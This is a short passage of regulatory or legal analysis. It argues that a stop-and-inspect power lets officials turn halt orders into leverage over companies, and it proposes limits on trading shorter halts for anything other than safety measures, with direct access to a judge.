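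No single default suits all four powers, and the stop-and-inspect power, as the legislature first drafted it, combines three of them. It lets the agency learn through inspections, delay through halt orders, and forbid through halt orders with no time limit. The drafters can separate these powers, but officials will be tempted to recombine them. A minister who may only delay can tell a company that its next halt will be short if it builds what he wants, which lets him command without a statute granting that power. To prevent this, the law would have to bar the agency from lifting or shortening a halt in return for anything except a safety measure connected with the danger it had found, and let a company go straight to a judge if it was offered any other bargain.
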